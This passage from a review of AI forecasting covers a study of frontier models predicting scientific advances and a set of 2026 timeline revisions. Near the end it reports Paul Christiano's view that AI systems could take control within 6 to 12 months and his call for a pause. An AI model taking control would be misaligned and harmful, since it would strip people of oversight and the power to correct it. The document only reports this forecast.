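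This method starts from a practical effect, so it avoids the doubtful step of converting a test score into one. But practical effects are harder to measure than test scores, as the disagreement over uplift at Anthropic shows.

The two groups in METR's pilot study also disagreed about practical effects. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for each outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR asked both groups to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to imply general AI, which they expected to cause enormous changes. The superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of these changes. Better data on AI progress would therefore leave much of this disagreement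 unresolved.

### AI models as forecasters of science

If AI could predict scientific advances, it could help researchers choose which projects to pursue. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this with 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight fields. They gave six models four kinds of question about advances that came after the models' training data ended:

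- Whether an advance would happen. The models were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.
- Which of four methods would achieve it. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.
- How to achieve it, in the model's own words. The best average score was 5 out of 10. The proposals were often plausible, but seldom close to what scientists actually did.
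- When it would appear. All six models gave dates that were too late, with median errors between 4 and 26 months.

One example concerned a type of drug that strengthens painkillers in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted this result for November 2029, and it appeared in December 2025.

The late dates are partly a result of how the test was constructed, because every dated advance in the collection had already happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster might give such a drug some chance of appearing in 2025 and some chance in 2030, but the test could include it only if it appeared early. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the correct date always fell within the next few months, and the model could not have taken this into account.

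The chance-level results do not have this problem, because Wu and colleagues mixed real findings with slightly altered ones. But telling a real finding from an altered one requires very precise knowledge of the experiment's outcome. A model could fail at this and still correctly predict that a field will advance.

The models predicted dates more accurately for AI than for other fields. Wu and colleagues scored each date as e^(−0.1m), where m is the error in months, so a perfect answer scores 1. The average score was 0.481 for AI, 0.286 for medicine, 0.272 for biology, 0.236 for physics and 0.198 for chemistry. If every date within a field had been wrong by the same amount, that error would be about 7 months for AI and 16 months for chemistry.

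AI research may be more regular than natural science, but Wu and colleagues also chose different kinds of event for the two fields. The AI events included new benchmark records, which tend to follow trends, while the natural science events were advances published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Even benchmark records can arrive sooner than models predict. In April 2026, the best score on a test of computer use was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted.

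In a small comparison on 100 advances in AI, people were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o given the same background material. The people answered after the events, however, and may have remembered some of them despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also much older than the best models of 2026.

The content of AI research is harder to predict than AI benchmark scores. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models a real paper's most important references and asked them to predict its title and abstract. The best system averaged 5.9 on a 1-to-10 scale of similarity to the real paper, compared with 4.3 for simply submitting one of the references. When the researchers used models to simulate a year of AI papers, the simulated papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote in the same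 period. A company that let such models choose its research directions might therefore explore fewer new ideas, even if it ran many more experiments.

### Who changed their mind in 2026

Most of the prominent forecast revisions in 2026 were towards faster progress. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is now a "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

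| Forecaster | Earlier view | Later view | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January: 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | March: much too low | Claude Opus 4.6's results |
| Kokotajlo | End of 2025: Automated Coder in late 2029 | April: mid-2028 | METR's faster trend and Opus 4.6 |
| Kokotajlo | August: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | November: likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
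| Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | November: by 2030 | Results in mathematics and data from AI companies |

The November change was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

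This conclusion does not fit well with the group's own grades. At 75% of the scenario's pace, progress on its other measures would be about five months behind by November 2026. If AI is less capable than the scenario predicted but speeds up research more, either research is easier to accelerate than the authors assumed or METR's estimate is too high.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also made new predictions after METR's assessment. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until safety and security are much better. thezvi agrees with the general direction of these changes in forecasts but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and argues that AI companies' earlier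 statements should already have changed their minds.

Naam wants forecasters to move the other way. He says they built their models without data on real work and should revise them now that OpenAI and Google have released some. His argument is strongest against forecasts that convert test scores directly into unattended work. It counts less against the November forecast, which starts from how fast Anthropic's models improve.

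Several people who moved their forecasts earlier relied on METR's assessment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, their forecasts share that error. Patel also drew on progress in mathematics, which anyone can examine, but he still has to assume that AI research will follow the same path.
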